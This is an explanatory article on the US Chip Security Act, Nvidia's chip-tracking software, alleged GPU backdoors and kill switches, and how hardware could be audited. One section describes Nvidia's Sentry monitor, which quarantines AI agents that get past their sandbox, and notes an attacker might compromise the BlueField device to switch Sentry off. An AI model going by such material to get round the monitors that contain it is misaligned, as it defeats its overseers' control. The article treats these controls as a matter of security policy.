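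Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it rules out the controls China fears. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes is weaker, because it only bars reading the act as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). A company could still add such a mechanism voluntarily, or another law could require one. But the clause contradicts the claim that this bill orders Nvidia to build a kill switch.

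The chip industry objected on other grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review, which got no response from Nvidia. Foster co-sponsors the bill and had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later actions support his account.

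In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres and that the company described as optional. A year later, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use it. The software will verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Two days after that report, Huang told senators he believed that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

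In July 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three China-related chip bills expected to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The last committee chairman whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. The House's final version, released on 8 December, includes the act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The bill was not yet law, but the House could vote on it within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026).

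### Disclosed and covert controls

Nvidia's promise of no kill switches became harder to interpret in September 2026, when the company announced a hardware watchdog for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Lacsina describes two layers in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*. The open-source software OpenShell runs each agent in an isolated environment and blocks access to files, networks and passwords unless a policy permits it. Sentry monitors the agent from separate hardware, Nvidia's BlueField-4 data processing unit, and can quarantine the agent within milliseconds if it gets past OpenShell.

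Sentry enforces preset limits on what an agent may access. It uses a separate processor that monitors activity on the server and can intervene independently of the main processor. It can't stop every kind of harmful behaviour, and it isn't a kill switch for the GPU, despite the headline. The same function would be a hardware backdoor if Nvidia had shipped it secretly and kept the controls for itself.

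| Control | Does the owner know? | Who uses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence, as announced in 2025 | Yes, and can decline it | The customer | Monitors GPUs and their locations |
| Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds | Yes, but must use it | The customer, for US government audits | Verifies identity and location |
| Sentry | Yes | Presumably the company running the agents | Quarantines an AI agent |
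| Trackers in server shipments | No | US investigators | Follow a shipment |
| Remote shutdown alleged in the H20 | No | Nvidia or the US government, supposedly | Would disable the chip; no proof published |

Reber had distinguished optional software under the user's control from controls hardwired into a chip. The rule for neoclouds falls between the two, since the tool is software that the customer knows about but can't refuse. A Chinese buyer might not find that reassuring, but knowing about a control lets the buyer test it, plan for it or choose another supplier, which is impossible with a covert one.

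Disclosing a control also doesn't make it safe from outsiders. Researchers have installed malicious start-up code on the BlueField-3, the predecessor of the device that runs Sentry. An attacker who did the same to a BlueField-4 could perhaps switch Sentry off, or use it to stop agents that were doing nothing wrong.

### What Nvidia could show

Nvidia can't fully meet a demand for proof that the H20 has no backdoor, even if the chip has none. One working example would prove that a backdoor exists, but to rule one out, Nvidia would have to account for every circuit in the chip and every piece of firmware it might ever load, and then show that the chips it sold match the ones it tested. No available test can do this for a GPU.

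Nvidia could still considerably reduce the doubt about backdoors in its chips. If it published a list of debug functions and who can unlock them, it would find it much harder to excuse an unlisted one as an oversight. It could also record the fingerprint of every firmware version it signs in a public log. A version made for one customer would then either appear in the log or fail to match it when the customer checked an attestation report. Finally, Nvidia could let an independent laboratory review the circuit design and compare randomly chosen chips with the layout file.

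Britain tried a thorough audit of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre near Oxford where British staff with security clearances could examine its products and source code. In 2019, after more than eight years, the audit still could not rule out a backdoor, and the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance. The staff had found many ordinary security flaws, which the National Cyber Security Centre did not blame on interference by the Chinese state. They also struggled to confirm that the code they had reviewed was the code running in customers' equipment, because Huawei's build process didn't reliably produce identical files from the same code.

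A similar centre for Nvidia in China would be harder to arrange. Nvidia would have to show its most valuable designs to people who might pass them to Huawei, now a competitor in AI chips, and American export controls might forbid the disclosure. A laboratory in a third country could reduce both problems if the American and Chinese governments trusted it. A smaller step would be to remove trade secrets from the materials the CAC demanded in July 2025 and publish the rest. Neither the regulator nor Nvidia is known to have done so.
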